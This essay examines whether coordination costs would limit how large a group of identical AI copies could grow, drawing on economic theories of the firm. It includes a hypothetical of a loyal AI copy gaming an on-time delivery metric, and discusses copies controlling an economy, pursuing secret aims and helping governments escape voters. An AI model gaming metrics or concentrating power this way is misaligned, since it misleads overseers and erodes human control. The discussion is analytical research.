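# Coordination costs and how large a group of identical AI agents can grow

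## Why agents with the same goals might still be hard to coordinate

An AI model is stored as a large file of numbers called weights, and anyone with the file and enough computers can run many copies at once, all with the same goals. Human employees want pay, credit and shorter hours as well as whatever their employer wants, and employers spend a good deal of money on checking and persuading them. Copies would have no such conflicts, so some writers expect a group of them to act as one agent however large it grows. Others reply that copies in different places learn different things, that messages take time to send and effort to read, and that combining many pieces of knowledge into one decision takes work. The disagreement is over coordination costs, meaning everything a group spends or loses in fitting its members' actions together. If some of these costs remain when all the members want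 the same thing, they might limit how large a single actor made of copies can get.

### Dai's claim and Shah's reply

In *AGI will drastically increase economies of scale*, a post on the AI Alignment Forum, the computer engineer Wei Dai (2019) applied the idea to companies. He considered how large a firm would become if artificial general intelligence (AGI), software that can do more or less any work a person can do, took over its jobs.

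Economies of scale, where a larger producer can make each unit more cheaply, push firms to grow. For instance, designing a product costs the same for a thousand buyers as for a million. Diseconomies of scale make a larger organisation do worse per member than a smaller one. Dai's example is the cost of coordinating people, which he takes to rise faster than their number. Ten people form 45 pairs who might need to talk to each other, while a hundred people form 4,950. Companies therefore grow to a certain size and stop. If all the workers were AGIs that tried to do what the chief executive wanted, Dai argued, "almost all" of the internal coordination costs would disappear and the firm could grow much further.

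*AGI will drastically increase economies of scale* lists the coordination costs Dai had in mind. In a "market for lemons", sellers know which used cars are bad and buyers do not, so buyers offer too little and the owners of good cars stay away. A principal-agent problem arises when someone hires a person whose aims differ from their own and whose work they cannot fully observe. Firms pay for audits because of such problems, and workers pay for signals, such as a degree that mainly proves diligence, to show that they are worth hiring. These are value-difference costs, meaning coordination costs that exist because the members of a group want different things. Dai's last item, "suboptimal Nash equilibria", is only partly a value-difference cost. It covers situations in which nobody gains by changing course alone, although everybody would gain if all changed together. Agents with identical goals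 can also get stuck in such a situation if each expects the others to stay put and they cannot communicate.

In the discussion under the post, Dai considered a monopolist that does not know the most each buyer would pay. Buyers have an incentive to understate it, so the monopolist sets one price and loses some sales that would have benefited both sides. Suppose a machine costs 60 to make and is priced at 100, and one buyer would pay up to 80. The sale does not happen, and the two lose a combined gain of 20. If buyer and seller were copies, the buyer would truthfully tell the seller 80 and the sale would go ahead. Taken to its limit, this reasoning favours a single owner for everything, and Dai wrote that, considering output alone, he saw no reason why copies of one AGI should not control the whole economy.

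Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher who was about to summarise the post in his newsletter, found this compelling on the assumption that developers can build AGIs which reliably try to do what their overseer wants. But he had a reservation about what he called information asymmetry. He meant that different copies know different things and may be good at different things, and that sharing knowledge takes effort even when nobody wishes to hide it. Dai had first taken the phrase in its economic sense, in which one party keeps knowledge from another for gain. Shah said that when he worked at large companies, he was not at odds with their aims, but the company's plan, so far as it had one, was too large and complex for him to understand easily. He suggested that even among perfectly loyal agents, it might be most efficient to leave most of them without the full plan, because communicating it would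 take so much effort.

Dai accepted that such costs exist, though he thought they were much smaller, and called them "coordination costs that are unrelated to value differences". A shorter name is information costs, meaning the costs of sending, reading, combining and waiting for information. These costs remain even when all members of a group want the same thing.

People who want to cooperate also face these costs. *Real-World Coordination Problems are Usually Information Problems*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, opens with a car dealership whose marketing staff advertise particular cars without telling the salespeople, who are then confused when customers call about them. According to the essay, the army and the marines had incompatible radios during the American invasion of Grenada in the 1980s, and an officer who needed to reach the other service had to find a pay phone and go through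 Fort Bragg in the United States. The difficulties are finding the right person among very many, having a channel to reach them, and sharing a language. A ruler whom everyone obeyed would not remove these difficulties, because the ruler would not know which two people should be talking either.

One reader objected that mixed motives and distrust nearly always contribute to such failures and may even cause the gaps in information. The essayist agreed that they play a role but argued that the large majority of cases would be solved if the right two or three people spent a day in one room. Handpicked examples cannot establish how large that majority is, but they do show which problems would remain among copies of one model. The copies would seldom misread each other's language, but a copy with a useful fact would still have to find out which of a million others needed it.

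Dai did not think that information costs would limit size, because a single owner could run each part of the economy like a separate company and step in only where joint action helped. Economists call this selective intervention. By the end of the exchange, Shah was more convinced that principal-agent problems are the larger cost. The evidence on both sides was thin. Shah had only his own experience of office life, and Dai had only a list of the inefficiencies of human firms, where the two kinds of cost are mixed together. Dai still had some doubt because the economist Robin Hanson had remarked that "even perfect value matching is consistent with quite poor coordination." Dai could not find anything Hanson had written about what else coordination depends on, and Hanson did not answer when Dai asked.

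### Earlier arguments about copied minds

Hanson made the remark in reply to Carl Shulman's *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms* (2010), which reached a conclusion like Dai's from a different starting point. Shulman considered emulations, programs that would imitate a particular human brain closely enough to do that person's work. Owners could copy them as cheaply as any other software. He called a group of related emulations a superorganism if its members were all ready to sacrifice themselves for the group's shared aims.

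That readiness is part of his method for keeping the members' goals alike. The group saves the state of one emulation and tests copies of it with psychological examinations, staged situations and direct inspection of the software until their loyalties are clear. It then runs as many copies of the saved state as the work requires. Because experience would slowly change what each copy wants, members agree in advance to be deleted after a limited time and replaced by fresh copies of the same state. Shulman concluded that any number of copies with identical and stable motives could solve collective action problems without a legal system above them. He thought billions of copies might staff an army, a bureaucracy and a police force without ever drifting from their original outlook.

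Hanson's reply, *Shulman On Superorgs*, raises several objections besides the sentence Dai quoted. He doubted that a large mind's values can be separated out like a small file and kept fixed while the rest of the mind changes. Parts of a big system that adapt to different local conditions may come to want different things, and finding and correcting the differences could take a lot of resources. Copies that have learned different jobs may also be hard to merge back into one mind. He thought emulations could get most of the gains Shulman described through property rights, contracts and trade, as people do. He noted that loyalty in species and human organisations is strong in small units and weak in large ones, and he expected groups with shared values to become at most somewhat larger than they are now.

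The pattern is weaker evidence than it looks, because Shulman's argument depends on saving a loyal member and restarting it from the same state, which no species or firm has been able to do. The point about merging is harder to answer. Deleting a copy before its values drift also deletes whatever it has learned. Saving its state first would keep that knowledge, but also the experience that was supposed to be the danger. A group that keeps its members' goals steady by deleting copies therefore loses knowledge. Hanson did not present this as one of the "other factors" he left unnamed, but it is the closest his reply comes to identifying one.

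Dai thought that AGIs would coordinate more easily than emulations. An employer who picked the best emulated mind for each task would end up with many people who had different values, whereas copies of an AGI could probably specialise and still share the same goals. That is a conjecture about how such systems will learn, and Hanson's worry about drift applies to it directly.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom made a more guarded version of the argument in *Superintelligence* (2014), in a passage that a reader later quoted under Dai's post. He wrote that bureaucratic inefficiency and agency problems work against economies of scale in human-run organisations. The parts of an AI system, he argued, need not have preferences that diverge from those of the whole, so the system could avoid "a sizeable chunk" of the losses from agency problems. Bostrom limits the saving to those losses and does not infer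 that one AI should run the economy. He adds that an organisation with perfectly loyal parts can pursue secret aims for a long time, because it has no disgruntled employees whom a rival could hire away or bribe.

### Why human firms stop growing

All these arguments assume that something limits the size of human organisations. Explanations of that limit usually start with *The Nature of the Firm* (Coase, 1937). Ronald Coase, a British economist, observed that his colleagues described the economy as a system directed entirely by prices, and that this description fails inside a company. A worker changes departments because a manager orders it, not because prices have changed. Coase saw a firm as an area of economic life where direction by a manager replaces buying and selling.

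Coase argued that firms exist because using a market has costs. A buyer has to find out prices and negotiate a contract for each exchange, often without knowing exactly what he will need. An employment contract deals with this uncertainty by letting the employer decide the details later, within set limits. Coase then asked, "Why is not all production carried on by one big firm?" His answer was that each further transaction is harder to manage. A firm grows until organising one more transaction inside costs as much as it would on the open market or in another firm. Suppose each purchase of timber costs a furniture maker 5 in time spent finding a seller and agreeing terms. If managing the first such transaction in-house costs 2, the second 3, the third 4 and later ones at least 5, the maker takes on the first three and buys the rest.

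Coase gave three possible reasons why firms stop growing. The cost of organising additional transactions may rise. The manager may more often fail to put people and materials where they are worth most. Labour or other inputs may become more expensive, because small firms have attractions that large ones lack. He connected the first two with what economists called "diminishing returns to management", and expected both to worsen as a firm's transactions became more spread out, more varied and subject to more frequent price changes. He thought the telephone and telegraph would tend to make firms larger by reducing the cost of organising at a distance, but noted in a footnote that an invention could have the opposite effect if it reduced the cost of using the market even more.

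Distance, variety and change would make a manager's job harder even if all the staff were perfectly loyal, which is a problem for Dai's claim. A firm of copies would avoid the third reason, which depends on what workers like, and would save whatever firms now spend on monitoring workers. But one manager could still follow only so much, and if more copies shared the managing, they would have to coordinate with each other. Coase's footnote also matters here, because AI might make contracts between separate firms cheaper too. Dai raised a similar possibility at the start of *AGI will drastically increase economies of scale*, recalling his earlier suggestion that AIs with different goals could coordinate by merging their utility functions, the formal statements of what each one wants. If dealings between firms became cheap enough, a firm of copies would have less reason to absorb its suppliers.

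### Sharing a side and sharing a plan

The size of a group of copies can mean how much activity one plan can direct, as in Coase's account, or how many agents would refuse to betray each other, as in Bostrom's point about loyalty. These two sizes can be very different.

A bloc is all the copies that share goals and would take the same side, whether or not they are in contact. A single effective actor is a group that follows one plan and revises it together when any member learns something important. If a relief agency runs one copy of a model in each of a thousand warehouses and then loses all its communications, every copy still wants food to reach the people who need it most, so the bloc still has a thousand members. The copies can keep to the plan they had when the lines went down, and since they reason alike, two that face the same facts will probably choose the same course. But if a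 flood then closes a bridge near one warehouse, only the copy there knows, and the other 999 keep sending lorries towards the bridge. For reacting to news, there are now a thousand actors of one copy each. If engineers restore a link that carries one short message a day, the copies can again plan next month's orders as a single actor, but they will still react separately when a bridge closes at noon.

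Information costs are the resources a bloc must use to act on one plan. They don't change its members' loyalties, which matters for whether power ends up concentrated. Suppose that copies of one model ran half the firms in a country and that information was very hard to pass on. Decisions would be decentralised, with each firm setting its own prices and hiring its own suppliers, and the economy would look much like a competitive market. Yet all the profits would serve one set of goals, and a rival could not bribe any of the managers. Shulman describes a war in which a first strike destroys the enemy but retaliation kills 90% of the attacker's own population. Individuals who care about their own survival would find that a disaster. A superorganism could treat it as a loss to replace with new hardware, because its members share the same goals, even if they communicate slowly.

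High information costs would make a bloc worse at tasks that require its members to coordinate their timing or share an understanding of the situation, such as answering an attack within minutes or planning production across many industries. A single actor can also include members of more than one bloc. Shulman imagined two governments that distrust each other, each staffed by its own superorganism, enforcing a treaty through joint inspection teams. These teams would have members from both superorganisms and follow one plan on behalf of both governments.

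Dai's forecast about nations needs the stronger kind of unity. He expected that some countries would put all their productive resources under one AGI, perhaps one that obeyed a supreme leader, and would out-compete countries that refused. Shah thought that law and politics would stand in the way. Governments already stop companies from gaining too much power, and countries with less efficient economies do not vanish, so the pressure towards efficiency is weaker than the argument requires. He worried that a government would use such a system to escape the control of its voters. Dai replied that inefficient countries would still lose resources, bargaining power and military strength. He recalled that many people in the West had favoured central planning when the Soviet economy seemed likely to overtake theirs, and that many intellectuals had earlier expected planning to do better on theory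 alone. He acknowledged that this is also a warning against his own way of forecasting. Copies would avoid the failures of central planning if those came from managers misreporting to their superiors, but might repeat them if no central office could take in enough detail to plan well.

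## What theories of the firm predict when no one has conflicting interests

Coase only sketched why managing one more transaction should cost more as a firm grows. Hadfield and Koh (2025) list seven later refinements of his idea in their survey, *An Economy of AI Agents*. They suggest that the obstacles that keep human firms from growing without bound seem "intrinsic to humans but not to AI". That fits some of the theories much better than others. To see which, one can assume that everyone in the firm has the same goals and check how much of the cost each theory still predicts.

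### Costs that come from conflicting aims

Oliver Williamson, who developed Coase's sketch into a theory of transaction costs, put most weight on opportunism, meaning that people will mislead a partner or go back on an understanding when it benefits them. The danger is greatest after one side has invested in something useful only to the other. Benjamin Klein, Robert Crawford and Armen Alchian analysed this situation, known as hold-up, in 1978. Suppose a foundry spends 100 on a die that stamps doors for one carmaker, expecting a price that will repay the 100 over several years. Once the die exists, it is worth only 10 as scrap. The carmaker can now insist on a lower price, and the foundry will accept anything that brings in more than 10 beyond its running costs. A foundry owner who expects this will demand an elaborate contract or not make the die. If the carmaker buys the foundry, the two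 no longer have a price to dispute.

Hold-up is a reason for firms to grow, but opportunism also works against growth. After a merger, the foundry's manager is an employee who may pad the budget or neglect the die. Copies with the same goals would have neither this reason to merge nor this problem afterwards. However, copies with the same weights can have different goals. Two that faithfully serve rival companies could hold each other up just as their employers would.

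Sanford Grossman and Oliver Hart, and later Hart with John Moore, traced the limit on firm size to ownership. No contract covers every event, and the owner of an asset decides whatever the contract leaves open. When one firm buys another, the seller loses that power and some of the reason to put effort and ideas into the asset, since the new owner may keep the gains. A merger can therefore weaken incentives even when it ends a hold-up. Holmstrom (1999), in *The Firm As A Subeconomy*, objected that this theory, taken literally, explains why individuals own assets but not why firms do. If ownership exists to motivate people, each asset should be owned separately, but firms own nearly everything their employees use. Neither argument gives a bloc of copies any reason to stay small, because its members would work as hard on an asset whoever owned it.

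Other theories concern the principal-agent problems on Dai's list, in which people shirk because nobody can fully observe their work. Hadfield and Koh think developers could design AI agents not to shirk, which would make monitoring unnecessary, but elsewhere in the same chapter they write that nobody can be sure what a trained agent is optimising. Even if the copies do share goals, some checking has to continue, because a copy that does its best can still be wrong. Hadfield and Koh warn that copies of one agent may make correlated mistakes, which don't average out as the mistakes of different people partly do. A bloc would save the money spent on catching slackers, but it might have to pay for other models or outside tests to catch its own errors.

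Dai relied on a broader list of this kind, *Firm Inefficiency*, a post on Hanson's blog Overcoming Bias. It describes more than twenty habits that seem to lose firms money, such as punishing people who bring bad news, keeping staff everyone knows are useless, and hiring for credentials that look good on paper. Hanson's working hypothesis was that coalitions inside the firm gain from these habits. Dai attributed nearly all of them to differing values, and the list helped persuade Shah.

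Hanson's list of inefficiencies is a poor guide to information costs, because it collects practices that firms could apparently drop at a profit. It omits the hours that one department must spend reading another's reports, since no firm could simply drop them. In one entry, a partial exception, Hanson asks what benefit there can be in letting departments keep information to themselves if they all work towards a common goal. Copies would have no motive for secrecy, but most of what one department knew would still stay there, because reading all of it would take the others more time than it was worth.

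### Costs that have nothing to do with motives

In the 1930s Austin Robinson and Nicholas Kaldor, economists working in Britain, both looked to management to explain what limits a firm's size. Kaldor distinguished supervision, which a firm can divide among any number of managers, from coordination, which means deciding how all the parts of the firm should fit together as conditions change. He thought a single mind had to do all the coordinating, so a growing firm would have to spread a fixed supply of it more thinly.

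The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel considers how copying might affect this limit in *What fully automated firms will look like*, an essay he developed with Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu. He imagines copies of an AI version of Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, replacing the company's 30,000 middle managers and reviewing every change to the code, while a central "mega-Sundar" absorbs what they all learn. Patel gives this picture only a 25% chance of being roughly right. If it is right, good managers would stop being scarce, but Kaldor's difficulty would remain until the merging worked, because until then each copy would know only one corner of Google and no single mind would have their combined knowledge.

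Hadfield and Koh cite the philosopher Michael Polanyi's remark that people know more than they can tell, which is why a firm can't pass an expert's judgement to a new recruit in a memo. Copying a trained model transfers all of its judgement, but not what other copies have learned on the job since training.

| Explanation of why firms stop growing | With copies that share goals | What is left |
|---|---|---|
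| Opportunism and hold-up | Disappears | Hold-up by suppliers outside the bloc |
| Loss of incentive when ownership changes | Disappears | Nothing inside the bloc |
| Shirking and monitoring | Shrinks | Catching honest mistakes, which copies may share |
| Coalitions and office politics | Disappears | Departments that know different things |
| Skills that are hard to teach | Shrinks | Passing on what each copy has learned since copying |
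| Limited attention of managers | Shrinks | Combining what many managing copies know |
| Orders distorted on the way down | Shrinks | Detail missing from an order, and misreading |

### How much is lost between layers

The theory of distorted orders, the last row of the table, is the most exact. Williamson (1967), in *Hierarchical Control and Optimum Firm Size*, used distorted orders to argue that a firm has a finite best size. According to the summary in Goubko and Mishin's *Optimal Hierarchies in Firms* (2008), he reasoned that human attention and communication are limited, so subordinates carry out only a fraction α of what a manager directs. The losses multiply at each level. If α is 0.9, people one step below the top carry out 90% of what the top intended, people two steps below 81%, and people three steps below about 73%.

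Suppose every manager directs *s* people and there are *m* steps from the top to the workers who make the product. The firm then has *s*ᵐ workers, each producing αᵐ of what he would produce if nothing got lost. Let a worker's full output sell for *P*, and let each member of the firm cost *w*. Williamson had pay rise by a constant ratio at each step up, but copies use much the same computing power at every level, so one *w* will do for all. This gives

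profit = *P*(α*s*)ᵐ − *w*(1 + *s* + *s*² + … + *s*ᵐ)

Each additional layer multiplies revenue by α*s* and costs by roughly *s*. As long as α is below one, costs grow faster than revenue and eventually exceed it.

In a made-up case, each manager directs five others, each member costs 1, and a worker's full output sells for 2. With α at 0.9, a firm with three steps has 156 members and a profit of 26. A fourth step brings it to 781 members and a profit of 39. A fifth brings it to 3,906 members and a loss of 215, so the best size is 781. Other values of α give very different best sizes.

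| Share carried out at each step (α) | Best number of steps | Members at the best size |
|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 4 | 781 |
| 0.95 | 8 | 488,281 |
| 0.99 | 46 | about 1.8 × 10³² |
| 1 | no limit | no limit |

Halving the loss per step roughly doubles the best number of steps, and each step multiplies the membership by five. A small improvement in communication therefore greatly increases the best size, and at a loss of 1% per step the limit is too large to matter in practice. The number of subordinates per manager matters almost as much. If each manager could direct fifty copies with α still at 0.9, the best firm would have six steps and about 16 billion members. This makes the large assumption that a manager of fifty communicates as much to each of them as a manager of five does.

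Whether copies would bring α to one depends on what α stands for. Calvo and Wellisz (1978) treated it as the effort that employees choose to make. They showed that the height of the hierarchy does not limit the firm's size if employees cannot tell when they are being monitored, but may limit it if they can. Copies would eliminate this part of the loss. Williamson himself took α to reflect limits on attention and communication, which are harder to eliminate. An order is much shorter than the thinking that led to it, so a copy that receives the order will understand the words as the sender did but won't have all the information the sender based it on.

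Williamson's multiplication also assumes that each step can only add errors. Hadfield and Koh describe a model by Zhong (2025) of a chain of decision-makers who may each correct existing errors or add new ones. Suppose each step spoils a sound instruction 5% of the time and repairs a faulty one 20% of the time. After many steps, the share of sound instructions settles at 80%, where each further step spoils 4% of all instructions and repairs another 4%. In the made-up firm, a worker's output would then sell for at least 1.6 on average, against a cost of about 1.25 including his share of the managers. Every new layer would add to the profit, so the firm's size would have no limit.

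Copies have an unusual advantage in repairing garbled orders. A subordinate that wants exactly what its superior wants can ask itself what the order was for, which a human clerk with other concerns may not bother to do. But it has only the shared goal to guide the repair. If the copy in charge of a warehouse gets a garbled instruction and does something sensible with it, the result will serve the bloc's aims but may still clash with what the other warehouses are doing. Copies may also share a blind spot, in which case the subordinate will pass on the error it ought to catch.

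Economists who changed Williamson's other assumptions have reached different conclusions about whether firm size has a limit. According to Goubko and Mishin, Yingyi Qian let managers produce as well as monitor and found that profit keeps rising with size. In Goubko and Mishin's own model, the firm has a best size if the cost of managing a unit grows more than proportionally with the unit's size, and may have no limit if it grows less than proportionally. They think both cases are possible with reasonable numbers. Their managers work for pay, but the same condition applies to identical AI agents if the cost is treated as computing power.

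### The cost of making context usable

Liu (2026), in *The Organizational Behavior of Agentic AI*, uses the term "contextual transaction cost" for the part of Coase's cost that remains among AI agents, which is the cost of making what one agent knows about a task usable by another. Williamson's transaction costs come from bargaining, contracts and the risk of being cheated, but Liu argues that among AI agents the costly transaction is often moving context. A planning agent must break down the work in a way that makes sense to the agent that does it, and a claim must reach the reviewing agent with enough evidence attached.

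Liu's formula adds up six separately weighted items for every event in a run: the text processed and the delay, the handoff itself, the detail lost in summarising, the drift in meaning, the effort of checking, and the overhead of governance. Adding another agent is worthwhile only if the gains from specialising, working in parallel, searching in different directions and checking exceed the burden of the extra context, computing and risk.

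Liu then simulated 8,000 invented tasks and compared six ways of organising agents with a single agent working alone, using a score that rewarded quality and success and penalised cost. Adding a manager agent lowered the score by about 8 points, and having a committee debate in ordinary prose lowered it by about 13. A shared notebook that every agent could read and write raised it by about 8, and changing the structure to suit the task raised it by 11. The best number of agents was one when they debated in prose. In the most favourable format it was between five and ten, depending on how strongly their errors were correlated.

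Liu built the context costs into the simulation, making them rise with the ambiguity of a task and with how closely its parts depend on each other, so the simulation's results can't confirm that assumption. The runs with real models are better evidence, but there are few of them. In the runs with commercial models, twelve for each arrangement, agents sharing a notebook scored 94.1 for quality against a single agent's 92.0, while the index of context cost rose from 0.9 to 9.8. A pipeline, in which agents hand work off through planning, solving, review and synthesis, scored only 89.0. With two weaker open models and eight runs each, the pipeline scored 76.2 and the single agent 68.6. The samples are too small to say whether handoffs typically lower or raise quality, but they do suggest that the context cost is real for small jobs that one strong model can do alone.

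Liu's agents passed text to each other. Patel expects future copies to exchange their internal representations directly, and concludes, "So, approximately no miscommunication, ever again." Direct exchange would prevent the loss of detail in summaries and drift in meaning, but the receiving copy would still have to process whatever arrived. In a footnote, Patel is also intrigued by the idea that firms might want to keep a narrow channel because it forces the sender to compress information into insight.

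### Copying the small firms

In case information costs do remain high among copies, Dai proposed selective intervention, an idea Williamson had raised in the 1980s as a puzzle about human firms. If a large firm buys a small one and leaves it alone except when joint action brings a net gain, the combined firm does at least as well as the two did apart. The same reasoning applies to every later purchase, so a single firm should end up owning everything. Since no such firm exists, selective intervention must fail somewhere. Williamson argued that the promise to intervene only when it helps is not believable. The owner can step in at other times too and will sometimes gain by it, and division managers who know this will behave less like owners of their own business.

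In *On the Design of Hierarchies*, Hart and Moore (1999) model identical people who each have time to think about only one task. One person may look for ideas about a hotel, another for ideas about an aeroplane, and a third for ways to use the two together. These ideas can conflict, since a hotel that is closed for refurbishment can't offer discounts to airline passengers. The most senior person with an idea carries it out, so a coordinator can block a specialist's idea, and the model lets one calculate the resulting harm. Hart and Moore find that an organisation should have mostly coordinators if the gains from coordination are large, have mostly specialists under a few coordinators if they are moderate, and split into independent firms if they are small.

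Suppose each of two specialists has a 60% chance of an idea worth 8. On their own, they can expect to produce 2 × 0.6 × 8 = 9.6. Now suppose a coordinator above them has a 30% chance of a joint idea worth 9. When she has an idea, she carries it out and blocks both specialists. Otherwise they go on as before. The expected total falls to 0.3 × 9 + 0.7 × 9.6 = 9.42, so the business is worse off with her even if she works for free.

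That result depends on Hart and Moore's stated assumption that all the value of an idea goes to the person who had it, so a senior person never gives way to a better idea from below. A copy would put its own idea aside in the 36% of cases where both specialists have ideas, which are worth 16 together. The expected total then rises to 0.3 × (0.36 × 16 + 0.64 × 9) + 0.7 × 9.6, or about 10.18. Here the coordinator does some good and no harm, as the argument for selective intervention predicts. But the gain over the two specialists is only 0.58, and the coordinating copy has to find out what the specialists have in mind before it acts. If the cost of finding out and of running the coordinator comes to more than 0.58, the bloc does best without a coordinator, leaving the hotel and the aeroplane as two separate actors that share one set of goals.

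In *Whence Scale Diseconomies?*, on Overcoming Bias, Hanson compared a dozen separate companies, each with its own chief executive, board and investors, with a dozen divisions of one large company. The divisions keep the same accounts and give their managers the same incentive pay as the companies would, and special shares let investors bet on a single division. The large company's chief executive looks for rare chances to gain by joint action and otherwise leaves the divisions alone. Hanson thought the evidence on profits showed that the largest firms are usually too big, so he asked why they don't run themselves like the dozen divisions.

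Hanson sorted the possible answers into "can't" and "won't". In "can't" answers, divisions are unable to reproduce what separate companies have, such as outside scrutiny by investors, or the respect that attracts good people to the top job. In "won't" answers, they could, but chief executives refuse to let it happen. Hanson found "won't" more plausible, because a chief executive who leaves the divisions alone has little to do and should perhaps earn less than the division managers. That conflicts with his status, so he has a reason to meddle.

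Arnold Kling, an economist who had discussed the question with Hanson, gave his own answers on the site Econlib. He suggested that chief executives overrate their judgement and that people join large firms partly to compete for status. He also pointed to risk, using the insurer AIG as an example. AIG's Financial Products unit relied on the whole group's top credit rating to write large numbers of credit default swaps, contracts that insure lenders against default. The unit would never have got started as a separate company, and Kling allowed that this might have been better. But he could also imagine a division that used the group's rating without taking excessive risk, in which case the rule that each division should decide as if it stood alone would be wrong.

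Dai applied the dozen divisions to copies, and most of the "won't" answers no longer apply. A copy at the top of the bloc has no status to defend and no salary to justify. Overconfidence could remain, because it is an error rather than an aim, and a model that had it would have it in every copy. Some of the "can't" answers also still apply. Eric Rasmusen, a reader of Kling's post, noted that a firm with many divisions has only one share price, so its owners learn less about how the market values each part. The AIG problem remains in a milder form. No copy would gamble the group's credit for a bonus, but if a thousand divisions draw on the same credit, somebody has to know the total they have drawn.

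Another of Kling's readers pointed out the general difficulty that head office must decide how much freedom to give the divisions while knowing less than they do. To step in only where it helps, head office must first find out where that is. Suppose a thousand divisions each make one decision a day, joint action would add 50 to the value of each of ten of these decisions, and studying a decision costs 1. Studying them all would cost 1,000 and gain 500, so the bloc would do better to study none unless the divisions can tell which of their own decisions are worth studying. Often they can't, because the gain depends on something happening in another division.

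The bloc is still no worse off than a thousand small firms, because it can always choose not to look. To that extent Dai's argument holds, and information costs alone are no reason for the bloc to break up. But if looking takes a lot of resources and joint gains are rare, its divisions would hardly ever act on a common plan. Rasmusen wrote of human firms that a company that decentralises completely stops being a firm and becomes a holding company.

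### Losing the test of outside competition

Shah found a different weakness in the dozen divisions. When separate firms compete, one can learn which methods work by watching which firms survive. Shah argued that divisions of one owner "live or die as a group", so this information is lost, though he guessed that the loss was small. Dai replied that each division could still keep its own profit and loss account, and that the owner could close any division whose losses exceeded its benefits to the rest of the company. He conceded that this comparison may be hard to make. Shah then explained that he had been imagining each division as a monopoly in its field, so that even an inefficient one had no replacement, but he wasn't sure that this would happen.

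Gwern Branwen develops the objection further in the essay *Evolution as Backstop for Reinforcement Learning*. He describes many systems as having two levels. The inner level, such as a company's planning department, learns quickly but may pursue the wrong goal. The outer level, such as bankruptcy, is slow and wasteful but measures what ultimately matters. If a business's only feedback were whether it went bankrupt, its owner would get a single yes or no after millions of decisions over many years, and couldn't tell which decisions were responsible. Companies plan because planning is a better way to learn, but the outer test is still needed to remove companies whose plans no longer match reality.

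Gwern accepts that large-scale planning is possible, since companies such as Uber and Walmart already solve enormous planning problems. Patel uses Gwern's argument to explain why one "gigafirm" need not take over the economy even if AIs can coordinate easily. He writes that an oversized company "risks having its internal optimization diverge from market realities."

The risk exists even when every agent is loyal. Suppose a bloc judges its delivery division by the share of parcels that arrive on time, and the division finds that quoting later dates raises this figure. A human manager might quote later dates to earn a bonus, while a loyal copy might do so because the figure is its best evidence of what the bloc wants. A copy in head office would see the same figure and be pleased. A rival courier with shorter delivery times would expose the mistake within months.

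Dai's separate accounts help as long as the prices in them have a reliable source. He proposed that merged monopolies would charge each other efficient prices. But if one bloc owns every steelworks and every user of steel, some copy has to calculate the price of steel, and a division's profit is only as reliable as that calculation. A bloc that sells to outsiders would still have its work partly tested, because customers can refuse to buy and badly designed bridges would still collapse. The bloc could also have several steel divisions compete. Patel wonders about something similar, whether an AI firm might give its departments more capital and computing power according to their results.

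How well internal rivalry replaces outside competition depends on how different the rivals are. Gwern notes that evolution needs things that replicate, vary, and undergo selection. Human companies vary and undergo selection, but they can't replicate, because a company that opens a new branch can't reproduce the people and habits that made the old one good. A firm of copies could reproduce a successful division exactly, but it would have trouble producing variation. Ten steel divisions run by one model can try ten different furnaces if someone thinks of varying the furnace. They're less likely to differ on an assumption that every copy shares, and there a competitor with another origin would be more useful than an eleventh division. Nobody has measured how much this loss of variation matters. Shah may be right that it matters little in a stable industry where the good methods are already known,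 and it presumably matters more where nobody yet knows what works.

### Predictions for an economy of AI agents

Hadfield and Koh expect AI agents to push towards larger firms. Agents that produce things also generate data, which can improve every copy in the firm, so the firm's costs may keep falling as it grows. Agents trained in one field may be useful in others, and cheaper coordination would let a firm hold many unrelated skills together. They cite a model by Chen, Elliott and Koh (2023) in which firms can merge their capabilities or split them up. In this model, as the cost of keeping different skills in one organisation falls and different markets come to value similar skills, the economy shifts suddenly from many specialised firms to a few large ones that operate across many industries. Hadfield and Koh add that this need not harm consumers, because a large firm does not necessarily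 have market power.

These forecasts are explicitly conditional on AI agents having lower coordination costs than people. The supporting argument is that artificial agents can send and process information almost instantly. But fast communication doesn't determine how much context an agent has to take in before it can use a message, which is the cost Liu tries to measure.

Coase's caveat applies to these forecasts too, since AI may also make dealings between firms cheaper. Hadfield and Koh report that AI agents might be able to read each other's source code and make their behaviour depend on it. In the theory they cite, this allows two agents with opposed interests to cooperate even in a single round of the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each side normally gains by betraying the other. Two firms whose agents could bind themselves this way would have much less to fear from hold-up, and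 so less reason for one to buy the other.

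## Local knowledge, and whether copies can pool it

Forecasts that AI will make firms larger assume that AI agents can send and process information almost instantly. In *The Use of Knowledge in Society*, the economist Friedrich Hayek (1945) argued that no central office could use all the facts an economy depends on. His main reasons don't depend on people lying or shirking, so they should also apply to copies, unless copies can pool what they know in ways that people can't.

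### Hayek's argument

Hayek was answering economists who wanted a planning board to direct production. He granted that if one mind knew everybody's preferences and every available resource, finding the best use of those resources would be a matter of logic. But each person holds only a few incomplete facts, some of which contradict what other people believe. So the practical question is whether it is easier to bring all these facts to one authority or to give individuals the extra facts they need to fit their plans together.

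Hayek thought that a panel of experts might well collect scientific knowledge, but he was concerned with local knowledge, the facts of a particular time and place. Somebody knows that a machine is idle, that a warehouse has spare stock, or that a steamer is about to leave half empty. Such facts matter because circumstances keep changing. If everything went as expected, a planner could write one plan and follow it for years. A real factory keeps running because its managers make small adjustments every day, and because supplier B steps in when supplier A fails to deliver.

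A central office usually receives such facts as statistics, which have to ignore small differences. A total of 500 tonnes of cement may include both bags beside the building site and bags in a damp shed 300 kilometres away. Hayek concluded that the decision must be left to the person on the spot. That person also needs some news from elsewhere, and prices supply it. When a mine closes, the price of tin rises, and tin users economise without hearing about the mine. Makers of substitutes see their orders rise and adjust too. Hayek didn't claim that people adjust perfectly, and he thought prices worked less well as signals when they were rigid.

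This argument mixes together three obstacles to central planning. There may be too many facts for a centre to take in, the facts may be out of date by the time the centre's answer arrives, and some may not fit any form the centre can use.

Large numbers of copies still have trouble pooling what each one knows, though the bottleneck moves from sending information to reading it. In *AI's Use of Knowledge in Society*, Brynjolfsson and Hitzig (2025) estimated that a model could consider hundreds of pages at once, or a couple of thousand at most. Suppose a million copies each write one page a day about local conditions. At 2,000 pages each, it takes 500 copies to read them all. If those 500 report to a single copy at the top, each can send it four pages, so the top copy sees one page for every 500 written. It could read more in batches, but its notes on earlier batches would take up room in the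 same context window.

Copies may think faster than the people in an office, which would shorten the wait for an answer. But a fact that is out of date by the time the answer arrives is no more useful to copies than to people.

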